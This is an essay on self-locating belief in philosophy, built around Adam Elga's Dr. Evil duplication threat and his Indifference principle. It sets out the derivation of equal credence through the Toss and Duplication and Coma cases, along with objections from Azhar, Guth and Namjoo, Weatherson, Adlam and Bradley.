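# Self-locating belief and threats against duplicated agents

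## The Dr. Evil case and the concepts it needs

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who one is, where one is, or what time it is. Philosophers distinguish them from beliefs about what the world is like, because a person can know a great deal about the world and still not know his own place in it. Some threats exploit this kind of ignorance. Suppose an extortionist cannot reach the man he wants to influence, but can make exact copies of him. He sends the same message to the original and to every copy, threatening to torture any copy who does not comply. Each reader has the original's apparent memories and seems to see the original's surroundings, so he cannot tell whether he is the original, who is safe, or a copy who could be tortured, and the question is whether he should comply.

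The best-known version of the problem comes from Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, a preprint of August 2002 that was published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2004. Elga used the extortion story to arrive at a principle about belief. Chen (2020), in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, has since used it in an argument about why time seems to have a direction, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) uses it in discussing how to spread belief over duplicates of oneself.

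### The letter and two replies to it

Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, from which he plans to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) cannot reach him, so it sends him a letter. The letter explains that the PDF has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation inside its "skepticism lab". Dup's experiences are at every moment indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and both men are now reading the letter. The PDF controls Dup's surroundings. If within ten minutes Dup does whatever corresponds to deactivating the battlestation and surrendering, the PDF will treat Dup well. Otherwise it will torture him. Elga stipulates that Dr. Evil knows the PDF never sends false or misleading messages.

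The PDF opens the letter with "Dear Sir" and apologises for not using a name, because the same letter has to be accurate for both recipients and "Dear Dr. Evil" would mislead Dup. Dup's surrender would deactivate nothing, since his controls belong to a replica. The PDF never threatens Dr. Evil himself, so a reader who was certain of being Dr. Evil could ignore the letter.

Elga describes two ways Dr. Evil could reason about whether to surrender. In one, he starts from the state he is in as he reads the message. He is sure that Dr. Evil and Dup are both in that state, so he ought to be unsure which of them he is. If he is Dup and refuses to surrender, the PDF will torture him. His plans for the Earth are not worth that risk, so he ought to surrender.

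The defiant line of reasoning begins before any letter arrives. Dr. Evil is sure that he is Dr. Evil and that nobody can break into his station. The PDF may be able to duplicate him, but he does not care what becomes of any duplicates. If it makes one, he should stay certain of who he is. By the same rule, the duplicate should be certain that *he* is Dr. Evil, and he will be wrong. That is bad luck for the duplicate, but he is no worse off than the other deluded inhabitants of the lab.

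Both trains of thought accept that the PDF can do what it claims, and both are entirely selfish. So the defiant Dr. Evil's indifference to duplicates does not answer the worried one, who is afraid for himself and has no more sympathy for Dup than before. The two trains of thought differ on whether Dr. Evil may remain certain that he is Dr. Evil after reading the letter. The defiant Dr. Evil thinks he may, even though the same reasoning would let Dup be equally certain, and one of them must be mistaken. Elga thinks only the worried train of thought is correct.

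### Beliefs about who and where one is

*Credence* is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who is unsure whether the Yankees or the Dodgers won the 1955 World Series may still lean towards the Yankees, with a credence of, say, 0.7 that they won. Dr. Evil can likewise be unsure who he is while leaning one way, so showing that he ought to be unsure does not establish what credence he ought to have that he is Dr. Evil.

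Most self-locating beliefs are ordinary. People get them from watches and street signs and, as *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) points out, can lose them again, for instance on learning that the watch is broken. An example by the philosopher John Perry, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), shows why such beliefs are philosophically odd. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his cart only when he came to believe that *he* was making a mess. The example also shows that "location" has to cover more than place and time, because Perry knew which supermarket he was in but had failed to pick himself out among the people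 in it.

David Lewis developed the standard account of such beliefs in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis argues that the knowledge they lack cannot be about what their world is like, because they already know all of that.

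A critic might answer that the gods have one more fact to learn. There may be a second possible world, exactly like theirs in every quality, in which the two have traded places, and neither god knows which of these worlds he is in. Lewis grants this, but replies that the god on the tallest mountain could be told which world is his and still not know which of its two mountains he lives on. The same goes for the recipient of the PDF's letter, meaning whoever is reading it, original or copy. Telling him that Dr. Evil is on the moon and Dup is in the lab does not help, because he already knew that.

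Lewis's remedy is to treat every belief as a belief about oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it does. Someone who believes that she is on the tallest mountain ascribes to herself the property of being there, which only some inhabitants of her world have. Lewis notes that this is nearly equivalent to an earlier device of W. V. Quine's, the *centred world*. Quine considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. If a world contains two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws, we can't say whether it is the world the cat wants or the one it fears until we mark which cat we mean. A centred world is a possible world with such a mark, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. In Elga's version it consists of a possible world *w*, an individual *i* who exists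 in it and a time *t*, written ⟨*w*, *i*, *t*⟩, and it represents one completely specific predicament.

Dr. Evil's problem has the same structure as the cat's. There is one world, *w*, containing a moon base, a lab, two copies of a letter, one man beyond the PDF's reach and another within it. The recipient has to divide his credence between ⟨*w*, Dr. Evil, now⟩ and ⟨*w*, Dup, now⟩.

Credences over centred worlds can guide action in the usual way. Lewis says that "very little" changes in decision theory when centred worlds replace plain ones, since the agent still gives each a probability and a value and weighs them. His example is an amnesiac who has worked out that he is lost either on an upper floor of the Stanford library, where the way out is down, or on a lower floor of the Widener library, where the way out is up. He has learned from books that there is a lost amnesiac in each building.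 Whether he should go down depends on which of them he is, and no further fact about the two buildings will settle that. Chen describes Dr. Evil in the same terms. A selfish man who does not want to be tortured has a motive to surrender if he believes "I am Dup", but not if he believes only that Dup faces torture.

Not everyone accepts Lewis's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Perry kept the ordinary objects of belief but changed the account of how people are related to them, so that two people can believe different things by being in the same state of mind. Chen says his own argument works on whichever model the reader prefers. The same seems true of the Dr. Evil case, which only requires that a person can believe "I am Dup" to a greater or lesser degree.

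Two predicaments are *subjectively indistinguishable* when the people in them have the same apparent memories and are having experiences that feel just the same. Lewis gives an everyday example that comes close, an insomniac whose state of mind barely changes through the night, so that at 3:49 he can hardly tell that it is not some other hour. The surroundings can differ to any degree, as the moon does from a laboratory. The memories need not be real. Dup is newly created and never had a childhood, but he meets the definition because he seems to remember growing up as a young evil mastermind.

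### O'Leary in the trunk

Elga uses a simpler case, which he takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to argue against just trusting those memories. O'Leary is spending the night in the locked trunk of a car. He knows that he will wake briefly twice, at 1:00 and at 2:00, and that the two awakenings will be subjectively indistinguishable, because by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first. Elga says that O'Leary, on waking the first time, should be unsure which of the two times it is.

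Elga agrees that people should trust their memories by default, but a further belief can *defeat* a memory, meaning that it removes the support the memory would otherwise give. For example, you may normally rely on your memory that nobody has tickled you in the last five minutes. But if you are sure that tickling makes so little impression on you that you would have forgotten it by now, having no memory of it is no evidence that you weren't tickled. The same reasoning applies to the objection that O'Leary should trust his memory and conclude that, since he remembers no earlier awakening, there probably was none and it is probably 1:00.

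O'Leary has a further belief of this sort. When the trunk closed on him at 9:00, he was confident that his state of mind occurred only once in history. At 1:00 he is confident that his present state, including his memories, occurs twice, and that in one of those occurrences his not remembering an earlier awakening is misleading. His memory would seem the same whether or not it was misleading, and he knows that he is in each situation at some point, so he cannot use it to tell which one he is in now.

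Elga treats Dr. Evil's case like O'Leary's. Before he reads the letter, Dr. Evil is confident that his state occurs only once. Afterwards he is confident that it occurs twice, once in himself and once in Dup, and that Dup's memories are utterly misleading about who Dup is. He should therefore stop relying on his own memories to conclude that he is Dr. Evil.

The parallel is imperfect. O'Leary will live through both of his awakenings, whereas Dr. Evil and Dup are two people, only one of whom lived the life they both seem to remember. O'Leary's memory also misleads him at 2:00 by leaving something out, while Dup's gives him a past he never had. Someone could therefore accept the verdict on O'Leary and still resist the one on Dr. Evil. But they would need to explain why these differences matter, because Elga's diagnosis relies only on the recipient's confidence that his state occurs twice and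 that his memories are wrong in one of the two places.

Elga assumes that Dr. Evil is confident that people can be duplicated, but not that anyone can fabricate memories from scratch. On that assumption, whoever is reading the letter has accurate first-person records of what happened to Dr. Evil. He should still trust them about Dr. Evil's childhood, bomb and battlestation, but doubt whether he was the one who lived through it. Elga admits that this kind of partial trust is unusual and gives a second example. If you are confident that you have just received memories from someone else's childhood, including one of holding a beloved one-eyed teddy bear, you should be confident that somebody once held such a bear and just as confident that you never did.

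The argument needs this halfway position. The recipient believes the letter because he knows from memory that the PDF never misleads. If he distrusted all his memories, he would have no grounds for thinking that Dup exists, and so no reason to distrust them.

### What Elga's stipulations settle

The recipient of a threat like this must work out whether any copies exist, whether the threatener (here the PDF) would really torture one, how confident to be that he is a copy himself, and what to do given that confidence. Elga stipulates that the PDF is honest, which settles whether the copy exists. It also settles whether the PDF would carry out the torture, but only if honesty covers declared intentions as well as present facts. A lab could truthfully report making a duplicate and then change its mind about torturing it when the ten minutes are up. Elga's wording seems broad enough to exclude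 that, since a letter announcing torture that never comes would be false.

The stipulation leaves open who the recipient should think he is, and Elga concentrates on that question. He says that what Dr. Evil ought to do depends both on what he ought to believe and on how his beliefs and values should together guide his action, and he introduces O'Leary to study belief on its own. He concludes that the recipient should give equal credence to being Dr. Evil and to being Dup. He gives much less attention to the step from there to surrender, which rests mainly on the judgement that Dr. Evil's plans are not worth the risk of torture. A more fanatical Dr. Evil might reject that judgement without changing his credences about who he is.

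Anyone who received such a letter outside a thought experiment would have to give some credence to worlds in which the letter is a bluff and nobody has copied anyone. In those worlds he is the original and the only person in his state. His doubt would then be partly about what the world is like and partly about his place in it. Elga's Dr. Evil does not doubt the letter, so he knows that there are two of him and is unsure only which one he is.

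## Elga's argument for equal credence

Elga bases his verdict of equal credence on a general principle he calls *Indifference*: "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Two centred worlds are similar, in Elga's sense, if they belong to the same possible world and represent subjectively indistinguishable predicaments. Centred worlds that belong to the same possible world differ at most in who the marked individual is or what time it is for him.

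Dr. Evil and Dup are in the same world and in indistinguishable states, so by Indifference the recipient of the letter should have credence 0.5 that he is Dr. Evil and 0.5 that he is Dup. Likewise, O'Leary, awake in his trunk, should have credence 0.5 that it is 1:00 and 0.5 that it is 2:00. If the PDF had made nine copies of Dr. Evil, ten people would be reading the letter in indistinguishable states, and each should have credence 0.9 that he is a copy. With N copies, that credence would be N/(N+1).

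### Why the predicaments must share a world

Elga contrasts Indifference with a much stronger claim, which he calls absurd, that *any* two centred worlds deserve equal credence if they represent indistinguishable predicaments, even if they belong to different possible worlds. For example, some non-actual possible world contains a brain in a vat whose experiences feel just like yours do now. The stronger claim implies that you should think it as likely that you are that brain as that you are the person you take yourself to be. Indifference does not imply this, because it covers only predicaments within the same possible world. How much credence a whole possible world deserves is a question about what the world is like, and some worlds are far more plausible than others.

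In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Elga holds that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3, which makes the three possible wakings equally likely. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) points out that Indifference does not license this, because it applies only to the two tails wakings, which share a world. Elga needs a further argument about the coin to compare a tails waking with the heads waking. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, instead summarise the case for 1/3 as dividing her credence evenly among three indistinguishable wakings. The two approaches give different answers if the coin is biased.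 With a 1/4 chance of heads, Elga's style of reasoning makes each tails waking three times as likely as the heads waking, so Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/7, whereas dividing evenly would still give 1/3.

Because of the same restriction, Indifference does not commit Elga to ordinary brain-in-a-vat scepticism. He distinguishes two sorts of sceptical hypothesis. In the first, your senses have misled you into believing many falsehoods about the world, as they would have if nothing existed except a single deluded brain in a vat. Elga thinks it reasonable to have very little credence in such a hypothesis, even if your evidence does not rule it out, and Indifference does not forbid this default bias. The second sort arises only if you are already confident that your present state occurs more than once. It is consistent with all your beliefs about what the world contains and differs only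 about where you are in it. Indifference allows you no default bias against a hypothesis of this sort.

Elga illustrates the second sort with a story that the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats" is providing all their sensory stimulation. Field thought the man could reasonably wonder whether he was a brain in a vat too. Elga agrees, provided the man is confident that some of the brains are in states indistinguishable from his own. If there are 99 such brains, he should be 99% confident that he is one of them.

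The details of this story are harder to fill in than Elga suggests. If the man is one of the brains, a program produced his view of the vats, and it is no longer clear why he should believe there are any vats. Dr. Evil is in a better position, since on Elga's assumptions whoever reads the letter has accurate records of Dr. Evil's life, including the PDF's reputation for honesty. But he has the same kind of worry. Before the letter came, he could dismiss the thought that he was a deluded prisoner in somebody's laboratory. Once he believes that the laboratory exists and holds a man in exactly his state, he can no longer dismiss that thought as a far-fetched story about the world.

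### Duplication with a coin toss

Elga tries to derive Indifference rather than rely on its intuitive appeal. He starts from a simple case he calls *Duplication*. After a man named Al goes to sleep, researchers make a duplicate of him in a duplicate environment. The next morning, Al and the duplicate wake in subjectively indistinguishable states. Al knew the whole plan in advance, and on waking he is unsure only whether he is Al or the duplicate.

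This case provides no basis for calculating a credence, so Elga adds an event with a known probability. In *Toss and Duplication*, the researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and then duplicate Al. The result of the toss doesn't affect whether or how they duplicate him, so his credence that he is Al should be the same as in the original *Duplication* case.

When Al wakes, he divides his credence among four centred worlds. In HA the coin landed heads and he is Al. In HD it landed heads and he is the duplicate. TA and TD are the corresponding tails cases. Writing P for the credences Al ought to have and H for heads, Elga makes three claims:

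(1) P(H) = 0.1

(2) P(H, given HA or TA) = 0.1

(3) P(H, given HA or TD) = 0.1

Claim (1) follows from a principle that links credence to chance. Al knew before he slept that heads had a 10% chance, and he has learned nothing about the toss since. Claim (2) concerns Al's credence in heads on the supposition that he is Al. The researchers duplicate him in the same way whether the coin lands heads or tails, so learning who he is would give him no evidence about the coin. Elga regards both claims as uncontroversial.

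Claim (3) covers the case in which Al learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga claims that this too should leave his credence in heads at 10%.

If all three claims are true, Al's credence that he is Al follows by algebra. By the definition of conditional probability, claim (2) means that P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] is 0.1, and claim (3) means that P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)] is 0.1. The two fractions are equal and have the same numerator, so their denominators must be equal, which means P(TA) = P(TD). By claim (1), Al's credence in tails is 0.9, so P(TA) and P(TD) are each 0.45. Substituting 0.45 for P(TA) in the first fraction gives P(HA) = 0.05. Al's credence in heads is 0.1, so P(HD) is also 0.05. Al's credence that he is Al is P(HA) + P(TA) = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

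Nothing depends on the figure of 10%. Any chance of heads strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same answer.

### Coma and Delayed Coma

Elga calls claim (3) the controversial one and defends it with another case, *Coma*. The experimenters toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but let only one of the two wake up. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and they put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, the duplicate wakes and they put Al into a coma.

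Whoever wakes can infer that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, which is exactly the information in claim (3). Elga therefore works out what Al should believe given that information by asking what Al should believe on waking in Coma. He argues that Al's credence in heads should still be 10%, as it was before he went to sleep, because Al has neither gained nor lost any information relevant to the toss.

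This defence has two steps. The first is that the person who wakes in Coma should have credence 0.1 in heads. The second is an inference from Coma to Toss and Duplication, where both people wake and claim (3) is about a conditional credence.

Elga supports the bridge with an intermediate case, *Delayed Coma*. Both Al and the duplicate wake up, as in Toss and Duplication. Five minutes later the experimenters put one of them into a coma, the duplicate if the coin landed heads and Al if it landed tails. Whoever is still awake after that has learned, in the ordinary way, that either he is Al and the coin landed heads or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga says that shortening the delay to thirty seconds should make no difference to what he ends up believing about the coin, and neither should removing the delay altogether, which turns the case into Coma.

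Elga calls one objection to the verdict about Coma "trust your memories, Al". The man who wakes remembers being Al as a child. According to the objection, he ought to trust his memories and so be confident that he is Al, and hence that the coin landed heads.

Elga replies that Al had trouble getting to sleep the night before, because he knew there was a 90% chance that the coin would land tails and he would go into a coma. If the objection were right, Al should wake up and announce with relief, "I made it!" He could also have worked out in advance that whoever woke up should be confident that the coin had landed heads, however it actually landed. Elga thinks this is plainly wrong, for the reason he gave in O'Leary's case. The man who wakes is sure that somebody was going to wake up in exactly this state however the coin landed, and this further belief defeats his memories.

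The reply is persuasive against someone who wakes up nearly certain of being Al. Elga credits a more modest position to the philosopher Jim Pryor, on which what Al knows about the set-up only partly undermines his memories of being Al, so his credence in heads on waking should be slightly above 10%. Elga rejects this too, but the joke about "I made it!" is much less effective against it, because someone whose credence in heads rose only from 10% to, say, 14% would not announce with relief that he had made it.

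### Beyond the simple case

In Duplication, Al is unsure only about who he is, whereas a real recipient of a threat would be unsure about many things. Elga deals with this in an appendix by considering any two similar centred worlds that Al thinks might be his, one centred on Al (A) and the other on the duplicate (D). Conditional on A or D, Al divides all his credence between the two, as he did in the simple case, so Elga can add a coin toss and run the same argument on Al's conditional credences. The argument shows that A and D are equally likely conditional on A or D. They must then be equally likely unconditionally too, because each conditional credence is the unconditional one divided by P(A or D).

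For example, suppose Al is 60% confident that it is raining outside. Then his credence should be 0.3 that it is raining and he is Al, 0.3 that it is raining and he is the duplicate, and 0.2 for each of the corresponding dry cases. Indifference splits his credence equally between being Al and being the duplicate in each kind of weather, but it does not affect how likely rain is or how likely it is that the threatener has made any copies.

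Elga adds that his argument works just as well for someone who is unsure what time it is, like O'Leary, or unsure of both the time and who he is. He concludes that Indifference is true in general. This extension seems sound if the argument works in the simple case, so the dispute is about the simple case.

### The charge of circularity

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (*Erkenntnis*, 2022), Feraz Azhar, Alan Guth and Mohammad Hossein Namjoo raise the most precise objection to the derivation. They accept claims (1) and (2) and the link from Coma to Toss and Duplication, but they reject the verdict about Coma.

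Elga says that Al wakes in Coma having neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo reply that he has done both. Before he slept he was sure he was Al, and he has lost that certainty. He has also learned that his identity is perfectly correlated with the toss, since he is Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. So any view he has about who he is should affect his view about the coin.

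They work out how large the effect is with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of new information. Let Pr(A) be Al's credence, on waking in Toss and Duplication, that he is Al, and let Pr(D) = 1 − Pr(A) be his credence that he is the duplicate. To avoid assuming what Elga wants to prove, they let Pr(A) take any value. By Bayes' theorem,

P(H, given HA or TD) = P(HA or TD, given H) × P(H) / P(HA or TD).

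If the coin landed heads, then "HA or TD" is true just in case he is Al. The toss is independent of who he is, by claim (2), so the probability of that is simply Pr(A). The denominator is the probability of heads and being Al plus the probability of tails and being the duplicate, which by the same independence is P(H)Pr(A) + P(T)Pr(D). So Al should multiply his credence in heads by the factor

F = Pr(A) / [P(H)Pr(A) + P(T)Pr(D)].

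Elga's verdict that Al's credence should stay at 10% requires F to be 1. F equals 1 only if Pr(A) = P(H)Pr(A) + P(T)Pr(D). If the coin could have landed either way, this equation holds only when Pr(A) and Pr(D) are both one half.

If Al wakes up 90% confident that he is Al, then F = 0.9 / [(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1)] = 0.9 / 0.18 = 5. His credence in heads on waking from Coma should then be 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, not 0.1. The table compares his credences with those of a man who divides his credence evenly between being Al and being the duplicate.

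| Credence in Toss and Duplication | Al divides evenly | Al is 90% confident he is Al |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and he is Al (HA) | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Heads, and he is the duplicate (HD) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Tails, and he is Al (TA) | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Tails, and he is the duplicate (TD) | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Heads | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heads, given that he is Al | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heads, given HA or TD | 0.1 | 0.5 |

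Both columns are consistent sets of credences that satisfy claims (1) and (2). Only claim (3) rules out the right-hand column, so without it the argument would not establish a credence of one half.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo also repeat Elga's algebra with F included. Solving for Al's credence that he is Al gives F × P(T) / [1 − F + 2F × P(T)], which always equals the credence he started with. With F = 1 this is one half, as Elga found. With F = 5 it is 4.5 / 5, or 0.9.

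Other writers have criticized the same part of the argument. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, had already questioned it, arguing that Al may have no precise probability for who he is. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares Elga's reasoning to a well-known mistake about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers to let the contestant switch. Many people see no reason to switch, although switching wins two times in three. According to Marcoci, Elga's argument depends on the kind of reasoning that leads them to stay.

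Two independent matters can become dependent once you learn something that ties them together. Jones and Müller, who say they are agnostic about whether Elga's argument is convincing, illustrate this with an example that has no duplicates. They replace "I am Al" with "I won the lottery" and "I am the duplicate" with "I lost". The lottery is independent of the coin. But if your chance of winning was one in a million, and you learn that either the coin landed heads and you won or it landed tails and you lost, your credence in heads for Elga's coin should fall from 10% to about one in nine million. Al's case differs from the lottery only if being Al and being the duplicate are "on equal footing", as Jones and Müller put it, and that does not follow from the laws of probability.

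### What survives

The formal point seems to me irrefutable within its limits, and it matters because some readers have valued Indifference for having a proof. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo quote praise for Elga from Carroll and Sebens, who write on the foundations of quantum mechanics, for deriving his result instead of postulating it.

Given claims (1) and (2), claim (3) is equivalent to the conclusion, but that does not by itself make the argument circular. Plenty of good arguments have a premise like that, and they are good because there is some reason to believe the premise that does not depend on already believing the conclusion. Elga made this reply himself in an email exchange that Azhar, Guth and Namjoo summarise. He suggested that claim (3) could stand as an "undefended premise" if it had independent appeal. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo agree that this would remove the circularity. Elga finds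 that claim (3) has such appeal, but they do not, and both sides are content to leave the disagreement there.

I think more can be said for Elga's verdict about Coma than this truce suggests. If the experiment were run a thousand times with a thousand different Als, the coin would land heads and Al would wake in about a hundred runs, and it would land tails and a duplicate would wake in about nine hundred. Exactly one person wakes in each run, so someone who has just woken can reason that only one waker in ten wakes after heads, without deciding how to weigh two people in the same world against each other. Elga comes close to this defence when he says Al is sure that somebody was going to wake in Al's present state whatever happened.

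A critic can answer that the man knows *he* woke, which is more specific than knowing that somebody did, and that this favours heads if he was already inclined to think he was Al. So the thousand runs do not prove the verdict, but they do give a reason for it that is not just Indifference restated, because they turn the question of which person he is into a question about how a coin landed.

Someone can accept Elga's verdict about Coma and still reject the step from it back to Toss and Duplication. Adlam (2024) rejects that step in *Against Self-Location*. She points out that in Coma the two remaining possibilities, HA and TD, belong to different possible worlds. Uncertainty between them amounts to uncertainty about what happened, and she thinks there is usually a right answer in such cases. In Toss and Duplication, Al is partly unsure which of two people he is within a single world, and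 Adlam holds that no rule of reason fixes his credence about that. If she is right, his conditional credence in heads, given HA or TD, has no fixed value either, because it is a ratio that depends on how he divides his credence between being Al and being the duplicate. So even if the answer in Coma is right, it can't be carried back to Toss and Duplication.

Delayed Coma shows a drawback of this view. Suppose a man spends the first five minutes 90% confident that he is Al. His credence in heads, given that he will still be awake afterwards, is 0.5. If the five minutes pass, he is still awake, and the right credence in heads is now 0.1, then he has to abandon the 0.5 he had assigned for exactly this event. Adlam accepts that conditional credences can fail to guide people in this way. She says that reading them as instructions for what to believe on learning something is only an interpretation,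 which is reasonable in most ordinary cases but fails here.

The two criticisms therefore target different steps of the argument, and they do not strengthen each other. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo accept that conditional credences should guide how we respond to what we learn, but reject the verdict about Coma. Adlam can accept the verdict but rejects that principle. Anyone who accepts both the principle and the verdict is committed to equal credence. Elga's argument is best read as showing what someone must accept to divide credence unevenly. A man who is 90% confident that he is Al must either wake from Coma thinking heads as likely as tails, knowing that only one waker in ten wakes after heads, or stop using his conditional credences to decide how to respond to what he learns. Neither option is contradictory, but I find both uncomfortable, the second more than the first.

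Azhar, Guth and Namjoo think Indifference is a sensible default even without a proof. They say that if Al has no reason to think he is more likely to be one man than the other, he can reasonably express that by giving the two equal credence. They also agree that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, assuming he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. They deny only that he could deduce the equal split from the description of his situation.

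Adlam discusses two arguments for a default of this kind, both from Builes, who defends a principle closely related to Indifference. One is that we lack the usual reasons for preferring one hypothesis to another, since "I am Al" is no simpler than "I am the duplicate" and explains no more. Adlam replies that when we treat the sides of a die as equally likely, the reasons that could have favoured one side, such as a hidden weight, happen to balance. In Al's case, she thinks no reason of any kind could favour either answer, and it is not obvious that we should respond to a complete absence of reasons as we do to a balance of them.

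Builes also argues that uneven credences force a peculiar disagreement. If Al is more confident that he is Al than that he is the duplicate, then his duplicate, who has the same evidence and reasons in the same way, is equally confident that *he* is Al, so each must think the other is probably mistaken. Adlam answers that this is troubling only if there is one correct way to divide the credence. If people may divide it as they like, two people can differ without either being at fault. This reply is consistent, but it only allows the defiant Dr. Evil to remain certain of who he is, whereas he claimed that he *ought* to.

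The PDF's threat is much stronger if Indifference is a requirement of reason than if it is only a default. If it is a requirement, any recipient who believes the letter must assign a probability of one half to being the one in the lab. If it is only a default, Dr. Evil could read the letter and remain 90% confident of who he is without violating the laws of probability. He would then estimate a one-in-ten risk of torture if he refuses.

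## Objections to equal credence

### A range instead of a number

Critics who call Elga's derivation circular leave Al free to be 90% confident that he is Al, but they still expect him to have some exact credence. Weatherson thinks he need not have one. He draws on the distinction between risk and uncertainty made by the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A proposition is *risky* for someone who does not know whether it is true but has good reason to give it a particular probability, such as 1/37 for each of the 37 slots on a fair roulette wheel. It is *uncertain* for someone who has no such reason. Weatherson's example of an uncertain proposition is that there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century.

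Weatherson's main complaint is that Indifference treats an uncertain proposition as a risky one. He thinks people start out uncertain and need evidence to justify an exact probability. O'Leary, awake in his trunk, has learned nothing that bears on whether it is 1:00 or 2:00. Elga still assigns each time a probability of exactly one half, and Weatherson doubts that a probability derived from ignorance is worth acting on.

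Weatherson's alternative is *imprecise credence*. The standard theory represents a person's beliefs by a single probability function, which gives each proposition one number. Weatherson uses a set of such functions. The person has an exact credence in a proposition if every function gives it the same number. Otherwise, the credence is the range of values the functions give it, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. When the person learns something, they update every function in the set by the usual rule.

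The recipient of the letter can treat his two possible identities alike without giving each a credence of one half, by giving each the same range. His credence that he is Dr. Evil and his credence that he is Dup might both be 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1. Weatherson adds a stricter condition for cases with more than two candidates. If the set of credence functions representing the recipient's beliefs contains one that gives the candidates certain numbers, it must also contain functions that give them the same numbers in every other order. So even if nothing favours one identity over the other, it follows only that the recipient should treat them symmetrically, which he can do with a range as well as with an even split.

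### The horse race

Weatherson uses the same idea against Elga's verdict that whoever wakes in Coma should keep his credence in heads at 10%. He replies that having no reason to raise or lower a credence is not a reason to keep it. The man who wakes has learned that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no exact credence that he is Al, he should no longer have an exact credence in heads. If his credence that he is Al ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, updating each credence function in that range takes his credence in heads from exactly 0.1 to a range of about 0.03 to 0.31. Statisticians call this spreading *dilation*.

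Weatherson supports this with a story about a horse race. Mack bets on a race with six runners by rolling a fair die and backing the horse with that number. Jane knows how Mack bets but knows nothing about the horses. Her credence that the die landed 2 is exactly 1/6, while her credence that horse 2 won spans a wide range. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won, so the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Weatherson thinks she should now be as uncertain about the die as she was about the horse.

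In his doctoral thesis *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, which defends Indifference, Bradley (2007) has the opposite intuition. He thinks Jane should now give each horse a probability of 1/6, because exact probabilities are based on information and should take precedence over uncertainty, which comes from a lack of it. He then changes the example so that there are only two horses and Mack chooses by tossing a coin with a 99% chance of picking horse 1. When Jane hears that Mack has won, she surely has excellent evidence that horse 1 won, and it would be odd for her to remain as uncertain as before.

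Weatherson is right about the fair die. Suppose horse 2 wins nine races in ten. Mack's die picks it no more often than any other horse, but horse 2 still wins nine in ten of the races in which Mack collects. So Jane learns nothing about which horse won from hearing that Mack has won, and if she can't say how likely horse 2 was to win, she can't say how likely it is that the die landed 2.

The biased coin gives Jane evidence about horse 1, and Weatherson's theory allows for this. If her credence in horse 1 ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 beforehand, updating moves the range to about 0.92 to 0.999. Bradley reports that Weatherson accepted a result of this kind in correspondence. The range stays the same only if it began as the full 0 to 1, which is a reason not to start with that range.

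Bradley objects that uncertainty would then be impossible to remove. Someone who has no idea how many cards are in a pack, and then learns for certain that there are 52, would supposedly still have only a range for the probability of drawing the ace of spades. But this does not follow from Weatherson's theory. Any sensible function in the set already gives the ace a probability of 1/52 conditional on there being 52 cards, so the range shrinks to that number once the person learns this.

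But Coma differs from the horse race in a way that helps Elga. Mack usually loses, so learning that he has won leaves only a minority of races, and which races those are depends on how good the horses are. In Coma, exactly one man wakes however the coin lands, so only one waker in ten wakes after heads. A man who knows this has more information than Jane, and Weatherson needs to explain why that man should replace his 10% credence in heads with a range.

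Weatherson also points out that a man who wakes will have sensations and stray thoughts, and can't be sure that the duplicate is as likely to have them as Al is. Bradley answers that we can suppose the two are identical down to the last molecule and wake in identical rooms, so that they think of the same things. This answer is most convincing in Delayed Coma, where both men are awake for the first five minutes and any stray thought occurs to both of them.

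### Bradley's own defence of Indifference

Bradley also has a positive argument for Elga's verdict about Coma, based on what he calls the *Relevance-Limiting Thesis*. According to this thesis, you should not change your credence about what the world is like just because you gain or lose a belief about your own place in it, provided you had not been uncertain about it. Someone on a rollercoaster who sees the top of the loop ahead will believe "I am at the top" when she gets there, but this gives her no new information about the world. Similarly, when Al wakes, he stops being sure that he is Al and comes to believe that it is morning. How the coin landed is a fact about the world, so Bradley thinks Al's credence in heads should stay at 10%.

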